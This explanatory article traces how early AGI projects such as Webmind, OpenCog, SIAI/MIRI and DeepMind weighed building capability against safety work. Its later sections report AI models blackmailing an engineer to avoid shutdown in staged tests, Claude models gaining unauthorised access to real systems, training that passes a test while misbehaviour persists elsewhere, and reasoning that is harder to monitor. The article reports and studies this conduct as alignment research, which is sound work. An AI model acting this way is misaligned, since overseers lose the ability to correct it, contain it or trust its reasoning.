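# Capability First or Safety First: How Early AGI Projects Set Their Priorities

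## What is an AGI project choosing between?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. An AGI project is an organisation or team whose stated aim is to build one, even if it also sells or studies other things. In the 2000s such projects were small groups. The best-known ones today, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind, are large companies or parts of them. Every project has limited staff, computers and time. It can use them to make its systems more capable, to make them safe, or to build products that fund both, and doing more of one usually means doing less of another.

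### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines AGI as AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans, including most paid remote work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent on the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a much stricter definition, which requires a system to be at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A system could match a well-educated adult long before it matched the best mathematicians and engineers.

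Some researchers reject all definitions of this kind. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human thinking is not general, and that a definition like that of DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis (a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can) leaves out physical skills such as walking. The choice of definition matters less for a project's priorities than this dispute suggests, because a project aiming at any of these targets has to make its systems able to do more than they can now.

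Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. For example, a team might train an existing model further until it solves programming problems it used to fail. According to the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), improvements increasingly come from this kind of refinement after a model's initial training.

Safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers did not intend. Casper and colleagues describe its aim as AI that is "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Their agenda includes filtering weapons-relevant material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it. It also includes uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker can do.

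Alignment is the part of safety research that aims to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. For instance, chatbots sometimes reinforce a user's harmful beliefs, which researchers call sycophancy. An alignment team would specify that the model should not do this, train it accordingly, and measure whether it still does. The weapons filter is not alignment work, because it removes knowledge without changing the model's goals. Confining an AI agent (a system that plans and acts over many steps with little oversight) to a sealed computing environment is not alignment work either, because it only contains the agent's mistakes. A project can therefore do a good deal of safety research and hardly any alignment research.

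### One budget, three uses

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems train and run on. Customers use some of it whenever a finished model answers their questions or writes their code, which engineers call inference. Capability research and safety research need the rest. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the constraint as a budget:

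$$i + x + s = 1, \qquad i, x, s \ge 0$$

Here $i$ is the share of compute that serves customers, $x$ the share that goes to capability research (the research share) and $s$ the share that goes to safety research (the safety share). In Gan's reference case, $i$ is 45 percent, $x$ is 50 percent and $s$ is 5 percent. To double its safety share to 10 percent with a fixed stock of compute, the laboratory must cut the customers' share to 40 percent, cut the research share to 45 percent, or take some of the five points from each.

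The 50/5/45 split is an assumption and doesn't describe any actual company. Gan reads Anthropic's 2026 accounts as showing that no more than 27 to 38 percent of the company's compute spending went to paying customers, well below the 45 percent he assumed.

A laboratory's safety share can fall while the amount of compute it uses on safety rises, because total compute keeps growing. In Gan's scenario the total doubles every six months, so a laboratory whose safety share fell from 5 to 3 percent over that period would still end up using a fifth more compute on safety than when it started. The percentage also depends on the base. In the reference case, 5 percent of all compute is about 9 percent of research compute, which is the 55 percent of the total that does not go to customers.

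The three uses seem mostly to compete for the same machines. Gan quotes the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic says there that it shifts this pool between customers, internal needs, and research and development for new models, and that demand has historically exceeded capacity. But it also warns that if its needs change, it may hold infrastructure poorly suited to them, so chips that suit one job may do another badly. The equation also gives every job a single label, although some safety work makes models more capable as well.

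Projects divide staff time in the same way. An engineer who spends the week speeding up a training run can't spend it testing whether the last model deceives its users. *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), treats labour, from both people and AI systems, as an especially important input to safety. To the extent that AI systems do the research, a project divides research labour by dividing its compute.

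Calendar time is scarce too. If a project holds a finished model back for three months of testing, everything that depends on releasing it moves three months later. But reducing the compute for research need not cause a proportional delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists. In that model, halving research's share of compute moves the finish only from month 18 to about month 22.

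### Three meanings of "first"

People who say that a project puts safety first, or capability first, may be talking about the calendar, the budget or a rule.

If "first" means earlier in time, a safety-first project spends its opening years on alignment and starts building afterwards. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a popular response to the dangers of AGI, promoted especially by leading AI companies, is roughly to solve the alignment problem before building any systems, and then to build only aligned ones.

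Putting something first in a budget means giving it the larger share, which is a very demanding standard for safety if read literally. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites both as commitments or proposals to shift resources toward safety. A project that met only the minimum of either would still give safety the smaller share.

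"First" can also mean that a project does both kinds of work at once but does not train or release its next system until the safety work has reached some standard. According to Gan, Anthropic's registration statement says the company has delayed releases and initially restricted access to models to keep its safety measures from falling behind the models' capabilities.

The formula that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report contains both a calendar order and a condition, which are easy to confuse. They lead to different actions when the safety work goes badly. A project that has only scheduled two years of alignment research starts building in year three with or without a solution, while a project that has made a solution a condition of building waits until it has one, even if that takes ten years.

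A hypothetical laboratory gives 60 percent of its compute to capability research, 10 percent to safety research and 30 percent to customers. It trained models for two years before it hired anyone to work on safety. But it follows a rule that no larger model goes into training until the current one has passed a set of safety tests. Its timeline and budget are capability-first, but its rule is safety-first. A hypothetical rival spent its first two years on alignment theory and still gives safety more compute than capability, yet it trains each new model on schedule regardless of the test results. The rival's timeline and budget suggest far more devotion to safety, but it puts capability first when the two aims conflict.

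(A rule is only as strong as its tests, of course. If no conceivable model could fail them, the first laboratory has no condition at all.)

As names for strategies, the labels differ mainly in the conditions under which a project will build more capable systems. A capability-first project builds more general systems now and works out how to make them safe by studying them. A safety-first project does not build more capable systems until there is good reason to think it can make them safe. A tandem project advances capability and safety together and intends to keep safety ahead.

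### The safety range and the capability frontier

Carlsmith has a toy model that covers all of these strategies. It places AI systems on a single scale of power, from weak to strong. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far. Its "safety range" reaches up to the most powerful system it can develop or deploy safely. Development is safe only while the top of the range lies above the frontier. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them, though he thinks the model extends to other risks that grow with capability.

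Three things then determine how a developer fares. Safety progress raises the top of the range. Risk evaluation estimates where the range and the frontier are, and where the next step would put them. Capability restraint holds the frontier back when it would otherwise leave the range. Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave that is partly covered in slime, which releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress), a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and the ability to stand still until they have cleared the way (capability restraint). The safety share of the budget pays for safety progress and risk evaluation. Capability restraint requires a decision to hold back, and a developer that sets a safety condition on its next step commits to holding back if the condition isn't met.

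To see how the strategies differ, suppose a developer's frontier is at 40, the top of its safety range is at 45, and it wants a system at 50.

- A safety-first developer stays at 40 and works on safety until it has good reason to believe that its range reaches 50.
- A capability-first developer builds the system at 50 and counts on studying it to bring the range up. Until that happens, it is outside the range.
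- A developer working in tandem builds a system at 44, uses what it learns to lift the range to 49, builds one at 48, and so on up.

The capability-first developer may well reject the premise and put the top of its range at 60. Carlsmith allows that someone who thinks the problem is easy would draw the line high, and that someone who thinks AI development is safe by default might not draw it at all.

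Capability-first and in-tandem projects can look identical for years if studying each new system happens to improve safety quickly enough. They diverge when safety falls behind capabilities, because only the in-tandem project has committed to stopping. Safe Superintelligence, a young laboratory, made this commitment in its founding statement, where it says it plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while its safety "always remains ahead".

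AI systems can help raise either the capability frontier or the safety range. In a follow-up essay, *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI labour advances capability research, and the better systems that result speed up the research again. In the bad case, this pushes the frontier beyond the safety range and people lose control. In the other loop, people use safe AI labour for safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint, which gives them safe access to stronger AI labour to use in the same way. Which loop runs faster depends partly on how a project divides its compute between $x$ and $s$.

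The model is crude, and Carlsmith lists many of its simplifications himself. Capability has many dimensions. Safety comes in degrees, so the safety range has no upper limit until one chooses an acceptable probability of failure. Developers have different ranges and frontiers, and a careful developer can exist alongside a careless one. A commenter on the follow-up essay argued that "safety range" is ambiguous. It could mean the most capable system a company could deploy safely if it did everything right by current knowledge, or the most capable system it could deploy safely given how well its staff actually coordinate. The commenter also doubted that the range and frontier move independently. Carlsmith agreed that they do not, but still finds it natural to think of risk as rising with capability and of safety as having to keep up.

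Because of this ambiguity, two projects with identical systems and the same rule might disagree in good faith about whether the rule requires them to stop. A project that judges itself by the best it could do will place itself further inside the range than one that judges itself by what its staff usually achieve.

### What counts as early

An early AGI project can be either one of the groups that set out to build AGI between about 2000 and 2015, or a young laboratory today that has not yet committed itself to products or investors. Few of today's laboratories fit that description perfectly. Safe Superintelligence, for example, whose launch Fortune (2024) reported in June 2024, promised to avoid the distraction of product cycles but already had investors.

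An early project has few or no customers. When $i$ is zero, the budget equation becomes $x + s = 1$, so every chip or working week given to safety is taken from capability research. This tradeoff is harsher than in a large company, which can also free up resources by limiting service to its customers. But an early project can change its split more easily, because the founders have not yet promised anyone a product.

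## What did the first AGI projects choose, and what came of it?

Few organisations set out to build AGI before 2015. The best documented are DeepMind, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), and the companies and open-source project that the mathematician Ben Goertzel led. Goertzel started building AGI straight away. SIAI also meant to build it at first, but turned to theory and spreading its ideas. DeepMind's founders worried about the dangers of AGI while building more capable systems. The three groups shared several people and donors.

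### Webmind

In early 1998 Goertzel and five co-founders planned to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. They had enough money for about three months, provided by the family of one co-founder, Lisa Pazer. Goertzel (2001) writes in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* that they meant to use pieces of the unfinished program, which they called the AI Engine, to predict financial markets, and live on the proceeds until the engine worked. The memoir is dated a week after the company closed.

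They relied on investors instead. Wealthy readers of a Wall Street Journal column put in money, a friend made a large loan, and a small Chicago venture capital firm then invested in 1999. Few of these people could judge the technology. One partner at the Chicago firm pitched Webmind to others as a good "cocktail party investment", because they would have a story to tell whether it succeeded or proved a swindle. At its peak the company employed 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil. Its AGI research team had 45 members, according to Goertzel's blog post *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010).

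The market predictor did well in the company's own tests but hardly sold, because so many frauds and self-deceivers offer the same thing. In April 1999 Goertzel said in a press release from Intelligenesis, as the company was then called, that it had to focus its applications on finance for the moment while continuing the core AI work. Soon afterwards it turned to software that sorted documents into categories. The document sorter and the final version of the market predictor used some of the engine's code but ran without the engine, so progress on the engine did little for sales.

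The team completely rewrote the engine's core in 1999 and 2000. Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, was the first in which all the modules worked together. It had hundreds of interacting settings to tune, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to start teaching it. Management had scheduled completion for mid-2002. But the dot-com crash had emptied the budgets of Webmind's customers, an overseas media company pulled out of a funding deal after eight months of negotiation, and a replacement round fell through. Webmind closed on April 2, 2001.

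Goertzel blamed bad luck, weak marketing, and the lack of a good process for turning research into products. He wished he had raised five years of money at the start, as chip designers sometimes can. He also cited Cyc, a project that had been writing down common-sense knowledge for computers since 1984, as proof that a company can survive slow progress. But his estimate that the engine was three-quarters finished is hard to believe, because his team had never been able to run it fast enough to find out whether it could learn. Five years of funding might have saved the project, or it might only have delayed its failure.

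His memoir describes no safety research at Webmind. The engine had a module for feelings, goals and motivations, but he presents it as one more part of a working mind.

### Novamente and OpenCog

About a dozen former Webmind employees regrouped within months to sell software for analysing gene and protein data, according to Cognitive Bioscience's *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001). Goertzel also started Novamente, which did commercial AI work and used some of the income to keep developing his design. Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008) describes a staff of more than 20 and lists clients including the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control. Novamente also worked on intelligent characters for online games and virtual worlds.

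This kept the project going much longer than Webmind had lasted, but the clients' needs shaped what the team built. *What would it take to move rapidly* estimates that Goertzel's colleagues had implemented perhaps 40 percent of the design by 2010. They had chosen that portion largely for its usefulness to Novamente's application projects, and Goertzel didn't expect it to deliver close to 40 percent of a mind's abilities.

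In 2008 Novamente released part of its code as the basis of OpenCog, an open-source project. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel recalls that SIAI and Novamente jointly provided the seed funding. The sums seem to have been small. SIAI paid for one full-time engineer and one part-time developer from January 2008, according to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*. That summer Google paid 11 students to work on OpenCog and a sister project in bioinformatics, according to Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008). *The Open Cognition Project* also lists tools for AGI safety among OpenCog's long-term goals.

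For a while OpenCog handled SIAI's development work. Goertzel held the title of director of research at SIAI, though he says OpenCog was the only research he directed there. *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (Google Summer of Code, 2009) still describes OpenCog as the umbrella for all of SIAI's applied research. But SIAI changed leaders in early 2009, and Goertzel says its relationship with OpenCog shrank substantially after that. SIAI later decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and he gave up the title.

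In a 2010 blog post, Goertzel budgeted $25 million for a properly staffed AGI project, with 33 people working for five years. He bet that they could produce an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly a small child's general abilities that people could then teach and study. About 10 people would develop the AI itself, and the rest would work on infrastructure, robotics, virtual worlds, testing and management. He included no safety positions, since he expected to learn about an AGI's ethics by experimenting on early versions.

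Salaries took up $4.3 million of the $5 million annual budget, leaving about $0.7 million for computers and an office. Goertzel thought existing computers were good enough, but he lacked programmers to carry out his design. He expected to have only a handful of people, funded for two years, and some graduate students at Xiamen University in China. Potential donors wanted a striking demonstration before they would pay, and he needed their money to make one.

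OpenCog did not produce human-level AI. Its maintainers still offer its components to researchers and businesses through OpenCog's code repository.

### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded SIAI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. SIAI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes a more cautious mission from the organisation's tax forms for 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Under either description, SIAI intended to build the system itself.

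SIAI had a design within a year. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out at almost book length how to give an AI goals that would benefit people and would survive as the AI rewrote itself. He assumed that such a system might become far more intelligent than its makers, so nobody could count on restraining it by force or keeping it ignorant, and its safety would have to come from its goals. Goertzel, then Webmind's chief technology officer, endorsed the work as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. In July 2001 SIAI started work on Flare, a programming language for building AI, but cancelled it in 2003.

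According to MIRI's history, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and most of the research effort shifted to that problem. But research was only part of what SIAI did. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, morality and AI that led to the community blog LessWrong, and SIAI brought in visiting fellows, many of whom had found SIAI through the blog. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director in 2011, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) that for most of its history the organisation had been busy with things like strategy research, community-building and rationality training.

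SIAI was safety-first in that it held back from building AGI. According to Goertzel's IEET essay, by 2010 its researchers were doing no practical AGI work because they thought an advanced AGI without a provably safe design would probably kill everyone. Its budget is harder to classify because a good share went to persuading and training people, which is neither capability nor safety research.

The budget was also small. In early 2011 SIAI staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that SIAI spent about $500,000 a year, a tenth of what Goertzel wanted for his team. It had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky's salary was about $80,000.

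Another donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. In May 2011 he discussed SIAI by phone with Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, and Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later. Karnofsky asked whether SIAI had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited, Tallinn answers that he knew only some of SIAI's research, and that its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem. He wanted to see more tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AGI down if it behaved differently from what its developers expected.

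Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. He thought SIAI should produce something commercially useful along the way, such as better speech recognition, partly to show that its insights were real. Tallinn replied that someone searching for the cure to a terminal disease shouldn't have to find other uses for it. Amodei doubted that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply to what happened, and suggested that a company like Google might change everyone's view of intelligent systems within a few years.

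In 2011, even SIAI's most sympathetic major donor valued it mainly for raising the alarm. Its leaders decided to change that, and in 2013 the newly renamed MIRI turned to technical research. Until 2018 it concentrated on mathematical problems that it considered basic to alignment. Its 2013 mission statement still included creating a smarter-than-human intelligence "with humane, stable goals" if necessary. Yudkowsky said in the strategy conversation that he had never had much hope of handing results to some random AGI project that was about to destroy the world. He expected the theory to help only a project that had worked with extreme care from the beginning.

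No such project appeared, and progress on the theory was slow. MIRI tried more engineering-heavy approaches in 2017. In 2020 its leaders became pessimistic that its existing research, or the field's, would succeed in time. Since 2023 it has mostly tried to warn the public and policymakers, and it now argues that the world should stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. In its account of the past two decades, MIRI writes, "Unfortunately, our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency."

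Organisations rarely say this about their own work, so the admission is fairly strong evidence that the research fell short of its purpose. It also suits MIRI's current message, since the field's inability to solve alignment in time would be a reason to stop. Lack of money can't fully explain the failure. MIRI received its largest grant up to then, $7.7 million over two years from the foundation Open Philanthropy, in the same year its leaders lost confidence. More money in 2005 might have helped, but MIRI itself attributes the failure to the difficulty of the problem and the lack of time.

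### DeepMind

Tallinn told Karnofsky and Amodei that, apart from Google, he did not expect big technology companies to make SIAI's work irrelevant, and that he would look instead to "neuroscientists and AGI startups". Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in London in 2010. It was an AGI startup led by Hassabis, a neuroscientist.

Legg had ties to both of the older camps. He had worked at Webmind before his doctorate, and in the early 2000s he and Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", when using it could make a researcher look like a crank. *Shane Legg*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, notes that Legg also set out his concern about existential risk from AI (the risk that it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, the site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. Thiel's venture fund and Tallinn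 became early investors in DeepMind.

DeepMind started with games. A game gives a learning program a clear score and unlimited practice, and a program that learns many different games without redesign shows some generality. In December 2013, the company described its first well-known system, which learned seven Atari video games from the screen images and the score. It used the same neural network design and settings for all seven. (A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, which learns by adjusting the strength of the connections.) Webmind's engineers, by contrast, had planned separate modules for reasoning, language and other abilities, and then had to make them work together.

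Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Its AlphaGo program beat a professional Go player in 2015, and a successor, AlphaZero, learned to beat the strongest Go and chess programs by playing against itself for a few hours, according to the newspaper profile *Google DeepMind founder and leader in artificial intelligence returns to Hamilton*.

DeepMind's founders talked about safety from the beginning, but the company's best-known work before its sale in 2014 was capability research. A project that pursues safety and capability in tandem can look like a capability-first project for years, so the record up to 2014 doesn't show which kind DeepMind was.

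### What came of the ideas

Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. They did not come from Goertzel's design, and SIAI's theory had little to do with how they work. Webmind began with some algorithms resembling neural networks, but Goertzel wrote in 2001 that his team had moved further and further from the brain as a model. Muehlhauser came closer to predicting today's systems when he guessed that the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". But MIRI wanted foundations for a different kind of system, with safety in the design from the start, and wasn't trying to make such a kluge safe.

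DeepMind chose the right family of methods, but it didn't make the discovery that convinced most of the field. In 2012 a University of Toronto group that was not an AGI project trained a large neural network to recognise objects in photographs and beat all competitors by a wide margin. It used two gaming graphics cards, and later researchers found that the same general approach kept improving as they added computing power and data. Goertzel's 2010 budget allotted six times as much to salaries as to hardware and office space combined, so it would have been a poor fit for this kind of research even if he had raised all of it.

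The early projects had more influence through people than through technology. Goertzel hired a future DeepMind founder and helped name the field. SIAI made Tallinn aware of the problem. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky also helped found, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Amodei was already arguing about AI safety with Tallinn in 2011, and with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser by January 2014, well before he ran his own laboratory.

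It's hard to say how much would have happened anyway. Legg might have co-founded DeepMind without Webmind, and the success of neural networks would probably have made more people worry about AI eventually. Tallinn's case is the clearest, because he said at the time that SIAI was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. His case also shows that persuading funders of the danger doesn't determine what they will fund, since he and Thiel supported both an institute that had stopped building AGI and a company that was trying to build it.

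### Why these cases can't settle the order

With one clear success among so few projects, the effect of their priorities can't be separated from the effect of when they started. DeepMind built early and succeeded, while MIRI's work on theory ended in disappointment, but Webmind and OpenCog also built early and failed. DeepMind differed from those two in technology, funding and timing, any of which could account for the result. Webmind started in 1998, before the hardware and data for modern neural networks existed, and ran out of money in a crash. DeepMind started in 2010, just before those methods took off.

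None of these projects got far enough by 2015 for safety to depend on whether they put capability or safety first. A safety-first rule makes a difference when a project could build something dangerous and holds back. Webmind's engine was too slow to teach, OpenCog was mostly unbuilt, and DeepMind's programs played games. In Carlsmith's terms, all of them were probably well inside the safety range. Goertzel's decision to go without safety researchers did no visible harm, but we can infer little from that about what would have happened if his design had worked. SIAI's restraint had no visible benefit, since there is no sign that it was close to building an AGI when it stopped trying.

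The projects also failed by different standards. Goertzel wanted to build a thinking machine and didn't, which anyone can check. MIRI wanted to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, and it judges its work a failure because it still expects the catastrophe. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is unlikely could agree that MIRI's research produced little and still reject its account of the consequences.

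## What is the case for building capability first?

The early projects ended too soon to show which order works, so the case for building capability first rests on argument. Most of the people who made that case took the dangers seriously. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) agreed at the outset that AGI will probably arrive this century, that it could end humanity or be the best thing that ever happens to it, and that a good outcome will take careful effort. Yet Goertzel was trying to build an AGI at the time, while Muehlhauser ran an institute that had stopped trying to build one.

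There are four separate arguments for building first. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

### Safety research needs something to study

In his 2010 IEET essay, Goertzel proposed a programme with four steps:

1. Build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers.
2. Study how they behave, paying attention to their ethics as well as their thinking.
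3. Use the results, along with conceptual work, to arrive at a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics.
4. Decide collectively, as humanity, what to do next.

He left the final decision open. People might go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world and stop anyone from launching something worse. The reasoning behind the programme is roughly this:

- How an AGI behaves depends on details of its design and experience that nobody can know until someone builds one.
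- Without such systems to observe, safety research is mostly guesswork.
- The first AGIs will be too weak to do serious harm.
- So a project should build early AGIs and learn from them how to make later ones safe.

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), an exchange of letters, Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, thinks that any real AGI must adapt to its surroundings with too little knowledge and too few resources. Its goals will change as it learns, so its builders can choose only the ones it starts with. He compares this to having children, since nobody can require parents to give birth only to "safe" babies. In his view, an AGI's safety would come mainly from its education, and people would learn how to educate AGIs by working with baby ones.

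Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argue in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015) that an AGI should be safe in its baby stage. When first switched on, it would have no experience, and only the knowledge and computing power that its developers gave it, so it couldn't yet charm them into releasing it or hide how clever it was. Developers could watch for signs that it was rapidly improving itself or learning about warfare, and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with.

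Goertzel also wanted to start soon. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argue that the same AGI design would take longer to develop in 2012 than ten years later, because hardware and programming tools keep improving. Starting early would therefore leave more time to work out ethical theory during development. By the same reasoning, starting early helps less as the tools improve. Goertzel and Pitt wanted serious work to begin before computing power became so plentiful that developers who cared little about ethics could rush ahead, and that opportunity has mostly gone.

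Muehlhauser replied to Wang that people can work on some safety problems before an AGI exists. For example, he said, nobody knows in enough detail what humans want, and philosophers and computer scientists can work on that now. He also asked whether Wang's reasoning would favour making a deadly bird flu virus even more dangerous, on the grounds that safety comes from more research on all related topics. Wang didn't answer that question directly, but said that nobody yet had the evidence to ask others to slow their research down.

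The weakest premise is that early systems are harmless, and the virus comparison is an objection to it. Today's AI models don't start out as babies in the sense that Bieger and colleagues meant. The researchers said that learning to read and getting internet access would give an AGI vast knowledge, and that developers must prevent such steps to avoid a fast takeoff. Chatbot developers instead start by training the model on an enormous amount of text, including text about warfare, fraud and blackmail, before anyone can teach it how to behave.

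Studying strong models has also had effects outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure their abilities, and a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blames poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

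These incidents happened during the testing that is supposed to make such systems safe. They weren't catastrophes, and Goertzel could fairly reply that developers learned from them.

### What researchers have learned from real models

If the argument is right, experiments on real systems should turn up things that theory would have missed, and they have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the known tendency of models from several companies to sometimes behave very badly in made-up dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 percent of the time, averaged over three such tests. The researchers tried several ways of training this behavior out.

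They began with about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced very similar temptations and didn't give in. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When they used transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much of this data brought it to about 1 percent. Then they tried conversations in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice did as well as 85 million tokens of staged temptations.

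The advice looked little like the test, so the model had apparently learned something broader than how to pass it. The model also did better on a separate, wider alignment assessment. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the staged temptations. That model almost never resorts to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaves far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

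This is good evidence for Wang's view that education matters. Kutasov and colleagues think the models probably picked up their expectations of how AIs behave from science fiction. In one experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. It's hard to see how anyone could have discovered this without a model to train.

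But Goertzel's third step was a solid theory, and methods that worked on a few models fall well short of one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Jack Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote this seven months after the study of ethical advice, and the two accounts are compatible. Kutasov's team found by trial that some training carries over to new situations and some hardly does. A developer who can only learn this afterwards can't count on the training to work on a model that doesn't exist yet.

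Newer models are also harder to study in one important way. Models often write out their reasoning as they work, which lets researchers check it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This trend works against Goertzel's programme, which would work best if each generation of systems made the next one easier to understand.

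Stronger models can do some of the safety research themselves, which no model could do in 2010. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on its own. For each of ten kinds of alignment failure, including privacy violations, it found a fix that improved benchmark scores without making the model less capable. But Kutasov's team had shown that a model can do well on the test it trained for and still misbehave elsewhere, so better scores are weaker evidence of alignment than they seem.

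In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub similarly considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. Researchers have learned a great deal about the models they built by building them. A capability-first project also needs those lessons to hold for the next, stronger model, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

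### Nobody can prove an AGI safe in advance

When Goertzel blogged about his plans for OpenCog in 2010, commenters who shared SIAI's demand for a provably safe design told him that building an AGI without one was essentially the same as killing everyone.

He replied that nobody will ever be able to prove a practical AGI safe, so a project that waits for proof will wait forever and give up all the good that AGI could do. He concluded that projects should stop demanding proof and proceed carefully on weaker evidence. His IEET essay gives three main reasons for thinking that proof is out of reach.

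One problem with proofs is that they apply to an idealised mathematical computer. Applying them to a real machine requires assumptions about physics, and physicists sometimes revise their theories. Goertzel adds that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting to eat us once we reach an IQ of 333.

The goal is also too vague for a proof, which needs an exact statement of what the system will achieve. Nobody knows how to turn the everyday idea of safety, or of friendliness to humans, into such a statement. Goertzel thinks people understand human values largely through experience and empathy. An AGI would probably learn them best by interacting with people, but that process comes with no guarantees.

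Goertzel's last reason is limited computing power. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computation to run. He strongly suspected that any system that reached high general intelligence with realistic resources would be somewhat unpredictable. Wang adds that a system with incomplete knowledge can do damage through ignorance, whatever its goals are.

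The vagueness of the goal seems the hardest of these to get around. Engineers routinely rely on assumptions about physics, and few people refuse to fly because physicists may one day revise the laws of motion. Goertzel's suspicion about unpredictability has held up well, though. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, long aimed to explain their mechanisms fully. According to Lindsey, it now puts more effort into research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team has made a similar change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where experiments can measure its progress. Researchers don't yet have a full explanation of a model, and even that wouldn't prove the model is safe.

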